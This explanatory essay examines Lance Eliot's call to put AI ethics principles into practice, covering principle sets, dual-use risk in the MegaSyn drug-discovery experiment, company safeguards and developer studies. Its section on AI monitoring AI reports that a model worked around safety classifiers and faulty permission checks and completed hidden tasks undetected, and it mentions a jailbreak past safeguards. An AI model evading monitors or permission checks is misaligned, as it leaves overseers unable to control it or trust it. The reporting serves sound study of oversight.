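# Lance Eliot on AI ethics principles and putting them into practice

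## Lance Eliot's argument and the principles he compares

AI ethics principles are short statements of what AI systems and their makers should respect, such as fairness, transparency and privacy. Governments, companies, churches and international bodies have issued hundreds of documents setting out such principles, most of them since 2016 and most without legal force. Critics have long pointed to a gap between the principles an organisation or government endorses and what its developers and systems do. Lance Eliot, a Californian AI scientist and columnist, has argued since at least 2020 that closing this gap matters more than writing more principles.

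According to his National Law Review biography, Eliot is a former University of Southern California professor who headed an AI laboratory there, worked as a technology executive and venture capitalist, and later held an invited fellowship at Stanford. He advises law firms through his company, Techbrium, and writes a column on AI for Forbes. The Daily Journal's *Lance Eliot* page lists 71 columns he wrote for the Californian legal newspaper between July 2020 and December 2022. The account of his views below draws on a 2020 article for the Society for Computers and Law (SCL), the summary and opening of a 2021 Daily Journal column, and the titles, dates and summaries of the 25 Forbes columns from March to June 2022 on Thinkers360's *Lance Eliot* profile page.

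### The argument of 2020

Eliot made his case in SCL's *AI Ethics principles are crucial and now developers need to walk-the-talk* on 12 August 2020. He wrote that developers had rushed out AI applications, many of them impressive, but that biases hidden in them were now producing discriminatory decisions, and that principles had multiplied in response. He cited a review of G20 countries' national policies by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states, and observed that the principles in it were largely guidelines and recommendations without the force of law.

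Eliot concludes that "the talk must become the walk", meaning that organisations should adopt the principles in tangible and measurable ways. He proposes five remedies: regulation that gives the principles the force of law, lawsuits against the makers of harmful AI, development methods revised to include ethics, published case studies, and automated tools that help developers comply. He concedes that all of these will take time, so he asks developers to follow the principles in the meantime and to press their employers to do the same.

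Eliot bases these claims on general observation. He gives no figures for how often developers disregard principles their employers have endorsed, and names no system that caused harm as a result. His point about legal standing is easier to check, and he returned to it the following year.

### Soft law and hard law

Hard law consists of statutes and regulations that authorities or courts can enforce, while soft law consists of guidelines, codes and standards that shape conduct but are not directly enforceable in court. Eliot (2021), in *An amazing treasure trove of soft law about AI*, counts ethics guidelines, codes of conduct and company policies as soft law, and treats soft law as the usual precursor of hard law when a new technology appears.

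The "treasure trove" was a database from Arizona State University. Its compilers, Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant, summarise it in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*. They identified 634 soft law programmes on AI from 2001 to 2019, about 90% of them from 2017 to 2019. Public bodies had created 36%. Only about 30% of the programmes publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcement or implementation, such as a committee, an indicator or an internal procedure, though some of the others may have had mechanisms they did not disclose. This finding supports Eliot's complaint better than anything in his own article, but the data is ageing. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI policy resources* page, the database is not regularly updated.

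Marchant draws a less pessimistic conclusion from the same data. In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), he argues that soft law works when it has legitimacy and credible indirect enforcement. His example is stem cell research, where the leading journals publish only scientists who can show that they follow agreed standards. Courts can also hold a company liable for damage caused by ignoring principles well established in its industry, and insurers can refuse to cover companies that ignore them. Marchant expects AI to be a harder case, because some guidelines would cost companies money, for instance by asking them to give up profitable ways of manipulating people.

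The record is mixed on whether hard law follows soft law. Pasqua, in *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, traces the transparency, accountability and rights requirements of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 back to ethics guidelines that an EU expert group wrote in 2019, which fits Eliot's description. Marchant gives a counterexample from nanotechnology. Some participants in discussions around 2006 insisted that only hard law would be adequate, but by 2021 the United States still had no statute specific to the field. An organisation that waits for its chosen principles to become law may therefore wait a long time.

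### What the principles have in common

Eliot relies on a single study for the content of the principles, *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019). The three researchers, at ETH Zurich, wanted to find out whether the many issuers of AI guidelines were converging on the same ideas. No central register of such documents existed, so they built their own collection of 84. They found 27 through four web pages that listed AI guidelines and 28 more through Google searches on six phrases, such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI". They found another 17 by following the references in those documents, and the last 12 by monitoring new publications until 23 April 2019.

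To qualify, a document had to come from an institution, refer explicitly to AI, take a moral position on what people should do, and be in English, German, French, Italian or Greek. One researcher attached 3,457 labels to passages in the texts, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles. Two researchers then sorted those 1,180 labels into categories and merged the closest ones into eleven themes.

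| Theme | Documents (of 84) | Examples of terms grouped under it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | explainability, disclosure |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | non-discrimination, equality, redress |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | safety, security, prevention |
| Responsibility | 60 | accountability, liability |
| Privacy | 47 | personal or private information |
| Beneficence (doing good) | 41 | well-being, common good |
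| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | consent, choice |
| Trust | 28 | trust |
| Sustainability | 14 | environment, energy |
| Dignity | 13 | dignity |
| Solidarity | 6 | social security, cohesion |

Eliot reproduces these eleven themes in the same order. No theme appears in all 84 documents, but the first five each appear in more than half, which Jobin and colleagues describe as an emerging convergence. The counts measure how often issuers raise a theme, not how much weight they give it. They also depend on who issued the documents. The United States and the United Kingdom together produced 34 of them, while no African or South American country is represented except through international bodies.

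The documents agree less on what the principles mean. Nearly all of them favour transparency, but some call for developers to disclose source code, while others call for disclosure of how they use data, of a system's limitations, or simply of the fact that AI is in use. They also differ on how to achieve transparency. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations mostly propose audits, while companies mostly propose technical solutions. Few documents define responsibility. Those that assign it variously name developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry, and they disagree on whether an AI system could be accountable in the way a person is. Many documents encourage public trust in AI, but one warns against too much of it.

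Some of the recommendations also conflict. For example, collecting larger and more varied datasets can reduce bias, but letting people withhold their data to respect their privacy can limit what is collected. Jobin and colleagues found no agreement on which principle should prevail in such a conflict or who should enforce the result.

Eliot attributes the failure mainly to developers who do not act on principles, but the study suggests that the documents also contribute to it. A company that publishes its source code and a company that puts a one-line notice on its website can both claim to have honoured "transparency". Anyone choosing a set of principles therefore has reason to check, beyond the list of themes, how much the issuer has specified and to whom an organisation would have to answer.

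### Choosing a set

Eliot most clearly endorses the principles issued by UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. The summary of his column of 14 April 2022 calls them "mightily important for AI adopters everywhere". Of the four sets below, only UNESCO's has a column devoted to it on the Thinkers360 list, and his SCL article mentions the OECD only for its review of national policies. Microsoft's principles were already in the collection that Jobin and colleagues closed in April 2019, and the other three sets came later.

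| Set | Issuer | Addressed to | What it contains | If ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation on the Ethics of AI (2021) | UNESCO | Governments first, then everyone who builds or uses AI | Four values, ten principles, eleven policy areas | No penalty; member states still owe UNESCO a report |
| AI Principles (2019, revised 2024) | OECD | Governments, and organisations that develop or run AI | Five principles, five recommendations to governments | No penalty |
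| Rome Call for AI Ethics (2020) | Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body | Companies, governments, religious bodies and others that sign | Six principles | No penalty; some risk to reputation |
| Microsoft's AI principles | Microsoft | Its own staff | Six principles, backed by an internal standard | Microsoft decides |

The fullest text is UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which its General Conference adopted on 23 November 2021. UNESCO had 193 member states at the time, according to Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*. The text's four values are human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusiveness, and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. Its ten principles cover most of the topics in the Zurich study and add others, including public education about AI and the involvement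 of affected groups in governing it.

Several of UNESCO's provisions are unusually concrete. It advises against any use of AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and against leaving life-and-death decisions to machines. It wants people to know when AI has informed a decision about them, and to be able to see the reasons if the decision affects their rights. They should also be able to take an objection to a designated member of staff who can review and correct the outcome. Where principles conflict, UNESCO prescribes a case-by-case assessment guided by proportionality, and any limit on human rights must be lawful and necessary. This only partly resolves such conflicts, because the organisation applying the principles must still weigh them.

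Governments apply the Recommendation voluntarily, and the OECD's online catalogue of AI policies still lists it as voluntary in an entry updated in May 2026, *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). However, UNESCO's constitution requires members to report on the measures they have taken. UNESCO circulated a questionnaire for these reports and gave governments until 30 September 2024 to name a contact person. UNESCO treats the answers as official national reports but publishes them only with the government's permission.

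Estonia's completed report gives some idea of what the duty involves. The justice ministry answered that Estonia would implement the Recommendation largely through the EU AI Act and its own national AI plans, and that it had used neither of UNESCO's two assessment tools. Estonia would have had to apply the AI Act anyway, so the report is weak evidence that the Recommendation changed anything there. The tools are used more widely elsewhere, and UNESCO (2025) reported that more than 70 countries were using its readiness assessment, which examines a country's laws, skills, research funding and infrastructure. The assessment measures how well prepared a government is, but it provides little information about whether any particular AI system behaves as the principles require.

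The United States will leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026, according to UN News' *UN laments US withdrawal from its educational and cultural agency* (2025). It was also not a member when the General Conference adopted the Recommendation, and rejoined only in 2023. Leaving will end the American government's duty to report, but American companies can still use the Recommendation because its guidance to businesses never depended on membership.

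At UNESCO's fourth global forum on AI ethics, in Riyadh in September 2026, the agency's deputy director-general said delegates would explore how to put principles into practice, according to Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026). Eliot had asked for much the same six years earlier.

The OECD principles are shorter and have had more influence on national policy. They call for AI that benefits people and the planet, respects human rights and democratic values, is transparent, robust and secure, and has someone accountable for it. The 2024 revision added, among other things, concern about misinformation and a call for ways to override or shut down a system that threatens to cause harm. *Soft law 2.0*, an article on the OECD's AI site, presents the principles as an important example of soft law, in which a multilateral body sets baseline expectations.

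More than 40 countries have endorsed the principles, Pasqua writes, and by 2025 the OECD's policy observatory listed over 900 national policies and initiatives in line with them, in more than 80 countries. Some of those governments might have adopted similar policies anyway, but a company that works in several countries can still expect regulators to recognise the vocabulary. Countries that endorse the principles face no legal penalty for neglecting them.

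The Pontifical Academy for Life launched the Rome Call in February 2020, with Microsoft and IBM among the first signatories. Cisco signed in 2024, as did leaders of several Asian religions at a ceremony in Hiroshima. The Rome Call's six principles are transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Microsoft's own six are transparency, inclusiveness, accountability, fairness, reliability and safety, and privacy and security. The two lists match almost item for item, so an organisation would have little reason to choose one over the other on content alone.

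The Rome Call and Microsoft's principles have different audiences. A signatory of the Rome Call makes a public promise alongside others and can be embarrassed for breaking it. Microsoft's principles bind Microsoft, which can rewrite them. The company has gone further than many by adding an internal Responsible AI Standard and an ethics committee called Aether. Pasqua cautions that such internal arrangements often lack an enforcement mechanism, and that companies may put reputation ahead of substance.

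A government department has the strongest reason to start from UNESCO's text, which is written for governments and comes with assessment tools. A business may prefer to commit publicly to the OECD principles, because so many national policies already reflect them, and then use UNESCO's more specific wording for its internal rules. For example, if a bank that uses AI to screen loan applications promises only "transparency", its developers could satisfy the promise with a sentence in the terms and conditions. UNESCO's version would require them to build in a notice to the applicant, a statement of reasons, and a way to reach an employee who has the authority to change the decision.

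## Deciding whether a use of AI is good, bad or both

Eliot calls AI that benefits people "AI for good" and AI that harms them, intentionally or not, "AI for bad". These labels can blur the differences between three cases that call for different responses.

A well-meant system can have harmful defects, such as the hidden biases that concerned Eliot in his SCL article. The developer's job is then to find the defects, for instance by testing for unfair results, and repair them.

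Some developers intend harm from the start. Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here* describes Xanthorox, an AI platform whose maker markets it as a tool for cybercrime. Ethics principles have little effect on people who don't want to follow them, so the response has to come mainly from police, courts and security teams. The World Economic Forum's *These researchers are deliberately designing a malevolent AI machine* (2016) rates deliberately dangerous AI as the hardest kind to defend against, because its designer can build in every other type of safety problem.

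Dual-use AI has a beneficial purpose but can also be used for harm. According to the Thinkers360 summary of Eliot's column of 1 June 2022, experts in AI ethics and law were worried about dual-use AI that "empowers so-called Dr. Evil projects", possibly even with self-driving cars. A dual-use system may have no defect and its developer may have no bad intention, so testing for bias or examining the developer's motives will not reveal the danger.

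Eliot probably took the phrase from an experiment that two drug researchers named the "Dr. Evil project". Wired's *Widely Available AI Could Have Deadly Consequences* (2022) reported the name two weeks before his column.

### The drug-discovery experiment

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, uses an AI system called MegaSyn to propose molecules that might become medicines. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited the company to tell a conference how someone might misuse such technology. Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and two co-authors published the result in 2022 as *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*. They admitted that they had never thought about misuse before.

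MegaSyn normally rewards a molecule for its predicted effect on a disease and penalises it for predicted toxicity. For the experiment, the researchers made the system reward toxicity instead. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. Some were known chemical warfare agents, although the training data contained none of them. Many others were new, and the model predicted they would be more toxic than the known agents. In Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, Urbina said the exercise felt surreal because it so closely resembled the company's normal work.

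The researchers did not make any of the molecules or check whether anyone could, and they chose not to narrow down the list. The experiment therefore showed how easily someone can redirect a drug-design system, but not that any particular new molecule is poisonous. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of cancer drug design, makes the same distinction and adds that the redirection is the hazard.

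Other experts disagreed about how much this mattered. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told Scientific American that in past weapons programmes, what seemed possible in theory had repeatedly failed in practice. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University said, in effect, that a fast supply of candidates could still speed up a weapons programme. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, thought the practical threat was very low because a toxicity score covers only a small part of what a weapon requires and states that want chemical weapons already have effective ones. Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions* points out that problems with stability, raw materials and manufacturing also help explain why AI had not yet produced miracle drugs.

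These obstacles are now less reassuring. According to *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences*, a 2026 review, the need for equipment, regulated chemicals and hands-on expertise still limits the risk, but general AI models are gradually helping people past these barriers. In its *System Card* (2026), the AI company Anthropic judged that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel one. The critics of 2022 had a good case about a system that only proposes molecules, but it is weaker for a model that can also guide someone through the laboratory work.

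### Four questions before building or releasing

A developer can start by asking what the system would produce if someone reversed its goal. Ekins and Urbina asked this only because of an outside invitation. Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, report that the same invitation led many other speakers at the Spiez conferences to rethink their research, and conclude that researchers' lack of awareness is often a bigger problem than their intentions. The question is just as useful outside chemistry. A bank might build a model to identify customers who are likely to fall for scams, so that it can warn them, but a thief who obtained the model could use it to choose victims.

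The next question is who will have access. In *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?*, Ekins wrote that his company had not licensed MegaSyn to anyone and used it only on clients' projects, under close control. He later recommended a waiting list for access to such models.

A developer must then ask which limits would reduce the danger. Ekins suggested that outsiders use such models only through an interface that steers away from toxic results and caps the number of molecules generated. Von Csefalvay objects that a determined adversary with scientists and a laboratory can assemble the same tools independently, so the controls would mostly burden honest researchers. His objection is strong where the capability is already freely available, as he argues it was in this case, and much weaker where only a few companies have it.

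*Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* examines another possible limit, which is to remove dangerous material from the training data. The MegaSyn result is a reason not to rely on this alone, because the system generated known warfare agents that were not in its training data.

Finally, the developer needs to know how much of the benefit would remain under the limits. Before the experiment, the company had used MegaSyn to look for drugs that would treat neurodegenerative diseases by acting on the same target in the body as nerve agents. A filter that blocked everything resembling a nerve agent would probably block some of those drugs too. Medicines and poisons have overlapped before, as when research on soldiers exposed to mustard gas led to some early cancer drugs.

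General principles do not answer these questions. "Do no harm", the everyday version of non-maleficence, forbids making a nerve agent, but nobody at the company wanted to make one. It helps much less in deciding whether to run the experiment, whether to publish it, and how much detail to include. Publishing might inform a criminal, but not publishing would have left other drug companies as unaware as this one had been. Transparency favours disclosing the method, while non-maleficence favours withholding it. Spiez Laboratory approved the text, the authors censored themselves, and the journal's editors and reviewers cut more. Ekins still asks in his slides whether the paper should have been published at all.

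Even under UNESCO's rule of proportionality, the developer has to estimate how likely misuse is, how bad it would be and how much of it a given limit would prevent. Those estimates have to come from tests and outside experts.

### What the leading companies restricted

OpenAI and Anthropic have turned some of these judgements into written thresholds. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A model with "Critical" capability also requires safeguards during development. An internal advisory group recommends what counts as sufficient, but OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice, with oversight from a board committee. The framework is much more specific than "do no harm", though OpenAI still decides whether its own models meet it.

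OpenAI's models improved quickly at cybersecurity. Their success rate in capture-the-flag exercises, a type of hacking contest, rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance*. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold. It paused one form of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold, partly for this reason and partly because of a separate incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. For biology, OpenAI promises in *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* to give institutions with suitable expertise and safeguards access to advanced capabilities.

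In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. When Fable's safeguards detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a less capable model answered instead. Anthropic justified the breadth of the biology restriction with a test on harmless viruses that carry gene therapies into the body. Mythos 5 was better than specialised models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of these viruses' shells, and Anthropic reasoned that the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

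Anthropic conceded that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and would catch harmless requests, although they intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The US government did not consider them strict enough and imposed export controls after a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic suspended both models. It restored them around 1 July with a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

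The company then began to narrow the restrictions. In August it cut the biology blocks by about 85% but still barred work such as virology and toxicology, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In September it began to let the public use Fable to find weaknesses in software, though not to write the code that exploits them, as Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains. By November, organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine could apply for Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The changes show how hard it is to estimate in advance how much benefit a limit will prevent. Anthropic could correct its estimate because the model ran under its control and it could see which requests the safeguards stopped.

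### AI that monitors AI

Fable's safeguards depend on classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. They are an example of using ethical AI to oversee unethical AI. Eliot proposed this approach in his column of 28 March 2022, summarised on Thinkers360, but warned that it "can be tricky".

One difficulty is the computing power that monitoring requires. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about a fifth as much as the activity it monitors. The company runs detectors on its models' internal activity and passes anything suspicious to more elaborate automated investigators. If the most serious alerts remain unresolved after 30 minutes, staff are expected to pause the work.

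A model may also evade its monitor. Anthropic found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to finish a user's task. These and related incidents made up less than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored, but that figure includes only the cases the monitoring caught. In separate tests, the model was among the best Anthropic had examined at completing hidden tasks undetected.

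In his column of 15 June 2022, Eliot discussed the idea of deliberately building toxic or biased AI "to ferret out and cope with other toxic AI", which he called controversial. A month earlier, he had considered using adversarial attacks, which usually come from wrongdoers, against "evil AI". AI companies already do something similar. Anthropic, for example, keeps "helpful-only" versions of its models, without safeguards, and uses them in some of its tests. Without such versions, a company would have little idea what its models could do if someone jailbroke them.

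The objection is that the defensive tool is itself dual-use. A thief who stole a helpful-only model would not need a jailbreak. Even a tool that only detects harm can be misused. MegaSyn's developer created its toxicity predictions to keep dangerous molecules out of medicines, but the same predictions guided the search towards them. Anyone who builds toxic AI for defence should therefore ask the same four questions about it, and first check whether existing examples of harmful output would train the detector well enough.

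### The dispute over open release

Open release means publishing a trained model so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Dr Sharadin, an academic quoted in HKU Bulletin's *The Threat of Harm*, argues that companies should stop training ever more capable models and releasing them publicly, because the potential for misuse is too high. Anthropic similarly worries about distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on Claude's answers and could then release the copied abilities without safeguards. Supporters of this view can point out that a downloaded model cannot be recalled. Anthropic was able to suspend Fable 5 within weeks of its launch only because users had no copies.

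Supporters of openness reply that secrecy also harms people. Brackmann and colleagues note that drug companies began work on COVID-19 vaccines shortly after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The published sequence also allowed a Swiss laboratory to reconstruct the virus within 33 days, so the example supports both sides. Von Csefalvay compares regulation to a cobweb that catches the weak and lets the powerful through.

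Restriction also gives a few companies and governments the power to decide who benefits. In September 2026 only some US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, which left out equally qualified scientists elsewhere. In their 2025 essay *Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI*, Schneier and Nathan Sanders urge scientists to steer AI towards uses that distribute power rather than concentrate it, though they do not address open release directly.

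The case for openness is convincing for most AI systems, because misusing them would add little to what people can already do. It is much weaker for a model that could help an amateur make a known weapon. A developer who is unsure which kind of model they have can restrict access at first and open the model later, but cannot restrict it once it is open.

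## Building the principles into an AI system

Once an organisation decides a system is worth building, its developers have to make the system reflect the organisation's chosen principles. Three of the five remedies in Eliot's SCL article concern this work: development methods that include ethics, published case studies, and automated tools.

Eliot wrote that many of the step-by-step methods for building and testing AI were "woefully lacking" in ethics. He argued that developers would be more likely to build in principles such as fairness and privacy if the methods covered them. Case studies would offer practical tips from projects that went well and warnings from projects that ended in disaster. He expected tools to reach the market gradually but cautioned that they were not a "silver bullet", because developers would still have to adopt them carefully.

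A framework from Digital Catapult, a London organisation that works with start-ups, combines methods and tools in roughly the way Eliot had in mind. *Operationalising AI ethics* (Morley, Kinsey and colleagues, 2021) describes its four levels. The first consists of five broad principles, and the second of more specific commitments such as "use data responsibly". At the third, developers answer questions such as whether the training data suits the intended use, and at the fourth they use practical tools such as software that detects bias in data. Start-ups return to the framework each time they check or evaluate the product. Three of the paper's authors work at Digital Catapult, so the paper is not an independent assessment.

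### The NIST framework

Eliot also saw promise in the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to the Thinkers360 summary of his column of 11 April 2022, people in AI ethics were embracing NIST's effort to write it. NIST published version 1.0 in January 2023. Organisations use the framework voluntarily, and it divides their work into four functions.

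"Govern" means that the organisation's leaders set policies, decide who is responsible for what, and make sure staff have the training and authority to act. "Map" means establishing the context, including what the system is for, whom it could affect and what could go wrong. "Measure" means testing for those risks and tracking them over time. "Manage" means deciding which risks matter most and what to do about them, which can include withdrawing the system. Governing continues throughout, and the organisation repeats the other functions as the system or its use changes.

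This gives ethics a regular place in development, as Eliot wanted. But NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will accept, and developers still have to turn a word such as "fairness" into something they can measure.

### Fairness in a hiring system

Suppose an employer promises that its AI hiring system will be fair. The system screens 240 men and 160 women, and shortlists 72 men (30%) and 32 women (20%). A common check is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. For women it is 20% divided by 30%, or 0.67. A rule of thumb in US employment practice treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, so by this measure the system looks unfair to women. Some laws on bias audits require employers to calculate the ratio.

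Now suppose that 80 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified for the job, and the system shortlists 60 of these men and 30 of these women. Qualified men and women both have a 75% chance of being shortlisted, so the system looks fair on this measure. The sexes differ on two other measures calculated from the same numbers.

| Measure | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants who reach the shortlist | 72 of 240 (30%) | 32 of 160 (20%) |
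| Share of qualified applicants who reach it | 60 of 80 (75%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| Share of unqualified applicants who reach it | 12 of 160 (7.5%) | 2 of 120 (1.7%) |
| Share of the shortlist that is qualified | 60 of 72 (83%) | 30 of 32 (94%) |

An unqualified man is more than four times as likely to reach the shortlist as an unqualified woman. A rejected woman could reasonably complain that the system gives men the benefit of the doubt.

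Greater accuracy would not remove the conflict. A third of the male applicants are qualified, but only a quarter of the female applicants are. A system that shortlisted every qualified applicant and nobody else would select men and women at those rates, so its impact ratio would be 0.75 and it would fail the 0.8 test.

Shortlisting seven more women would raise the ratio to 0.81, which passes the test, but the effect on the other measures depends on which women are added. If all seven are qualified, a qualified woman's chance of being shortlisted rises to 92.5%, while a qualified man's stays at 75%. If none are qualified, the chances of qualified men and women remain equal, and unqualified applicants of both sexes have the same 7.5% chance, but the employer has to interview seven more unqualified people. In the United States, selecting people because of their sex to improve a ratio could be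 unlawful, so the employer would need legal advice first.

These calculations also depend on the employer knowing who is qualified. In practice it might rely on past managers' ratings, and if those managers underrated women, the equal 75% figures would hide the bias. Deleting each applicant's sex from the data may not help, because other details, such as a career break, can be a proxy for it. Eliot wrote about this problem, proxy discrimination, in April 2022. Morley and colleagues add that removing characteristics such as race might work in a credit-scoring system but could make a medical system less accurate and therefore harmful.

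A developer can calculate every figure in the table, but cannot tell from the word "fairness" which one should count. That choice determines who gets an interview, so a named manager with authority over hiring should make it, in consultation with lawyers and, if possible, people the system will affect. Under NIST's framework, the employer would appoint this manager as part of the "govern" function and define "qualified" as part of "map". The developers would calculate the figures as part of "measure", and the manager would decide how to respond as part of "manage".

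The manager should record the chosen measure, the alternatives, the reasons, and the definition of "qualified" before the results come in. Otherwise the employer could report whichever measure turned out best.

### What changes developers' behaviour

Eliot expects developers who are more aware of ethics to build better systems. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested a similar idea in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, intends its code to serve as a basis for ethical decisions.

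The researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, and asked them to imagine they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company followed the ACM code and saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then said what they would do in 11 situations, most of which came from questions developers had asked online.

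The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the situations, for students or for professionals. One situation concerned software that cheats on a test. Of the 49 professionals who saw the code, 21 said they would write the software, as did 21 of the 56 who did not.

The experiment measured intentions rather than behaviour, and a larger sample might have revealed a small effect. Because the comparison group had also read that the company valued ethics, the result is evidence that a code adds little to a general appeal but does not rule out an effect from the appeal itself.

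The same experiment offers some support for case studies. The cheating situation resembled "Dieselgate", in which Volkswagen cars ran software that reduced their emissions only during inspections. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards had been willing to write the cheating software, and students who did not mention it were significantly more willing. The comparison was not randomised, so the students who knew about Dieselgate may already have cared more about ethics. An experiment that gave case studies to a random half of developers would be a better test of Eliot's remedy.

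Enforcement seems to matter more than the text of a code. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, cites a meta-analysis that pooled earlier studies of codes of ethics in workplaces generally. It found that merely having a code had no discernible effect. Codes reduced unethical behaviour only where organisations made them part of their culture and actively enforced them.

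Developers report a shortage of practical help. Morley and colleagues surveyed 54 people who work on AI and interviewed six. In the survey, 91% said that designing AI ethically was very important, but many understood this mainly as data protection. Only 13% had used ethical design specifications, which set out what a product must do to meet a principle, while 28% said they would find them useful. The gap was much smaller for codes of conduct, which 20% had used and 24% said they would find useful. One interviewee said of doing the right thing, "we just don't know what that is or how to do ...".

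The interviewees were all in the United Kingdom and the survey was too small for statistical conclusions, but the answers fit Eliot's complaint about methods. Morley and colleagues recommend that developers make an ethics review as routine as a code review, with reminders in the project management software they already use. They also call for detailed case studies of good design. One interviewee had asked for examples like these to use as a yardstick.

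The study also shows a weakness in Eliot's interim advice that developers press their employers to follow the principles. Fewer than two-thirds of respondents knew whom to approach with a concern or felt confident that anyone would listen. Interviewees warned that developers who speak up without support from senior managers risk retaliation and burnout. Yet only 13% of respondents thought executives should be responsible for ethical design. Employers who want developers to raise problems need to name a senior person who must respond.

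Experienced developers can interpret the same principle differently. Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Principles in Practice*, interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, about the Australian government's eight AI ethics principles. Some took fairness to mean training a system on varied data, others took it to mean removing identifying details, and one said that the people who bear a system's burdens should also receive its benefits. One participant thought that a loan system should treat every population the same way, but that medical researchers sometimes need to exclude groups to detect an effect.

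Participants also disagreed about who is responsible for a system after it leaves the laboratory. One said its creator was as responsible as the people who decide how to use it, while another said developers could not control what happened ten years later. The participants were volunteers at a single research agency, and commercial developers might answer differently. Still, if the hiring system's developers chose the measure of fairness on their own, the result could depend on who was on the project.

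Familiarity with the principles also varies by job. Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer (2025), in *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI*, surveyed 414 people in 43 countries in August and September 2024. Product managers and the analysts who define a system's requirements generally reported more familiarity with the principles than software testers, who knew less about most principles other than privacy and data protection. Yet testers often check whether a system works equally well for different groups. People in government and mid-sized companies described stronger ethical practices than those in smaller or less structured organisations.

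The survey relied on self-reports, and nearly half of the participants were in North America, but it still suggests that Eliot's focus on "developers" is too narrow. In the hiring example, a manager might choose the measure, a developer might write the code that calculates it, and a tester might be the first to notice a problem. All three need to know what the employer meant by fairness.

### Whether better methods are enough

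Mittelstadt argues that principles have helped medicine because of conditions that AI development lacks, such as a shared aim. Doctors and patients both want the patient to get better, and doctors have a duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers mostly work for companies whose interests can conflict with those of the people their systems affect. In the hiring example, the employer pays for the system, and rejected applicants have no say in its design. Eliot's remedies for development do not change this, because even if a revised method required developers to consult applicants, the employer would still decide how much weight to give their answers. Regulation, which Eliot also proposes, could do more by giving employers a legal duty towards applicants.

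Medicine also has professional norms that doctors have developed over centuries, often in response to disasters. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on people, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed abuses in American research, including the Tuskegee syphilis study. Case studies, which Mittelstadt also recommends, could help AI developers learn from failures in a similar way. But it is hard to get companies to publish accounts that might embarrass them or help someone sue them.

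Eliot's proposals on methods and tools most directly address another of Mittelstadt's complaints, that the AI field has no proven ways to put principles into practice. Hospitals, by contrast, have ethics committees and review boards that work through difficult cases and revise their rules. Methods for designing technology around human values existed in 2019, but researchers had mostly tried them in universities. Developers could use these methods to consider ethical questions and still build a system that didn't reflect the answers. The methods also cost money, so a company under pressure to release a product might drop them. Eliot is right that developers need better methods, but his article offers no evidence that any particular method works.

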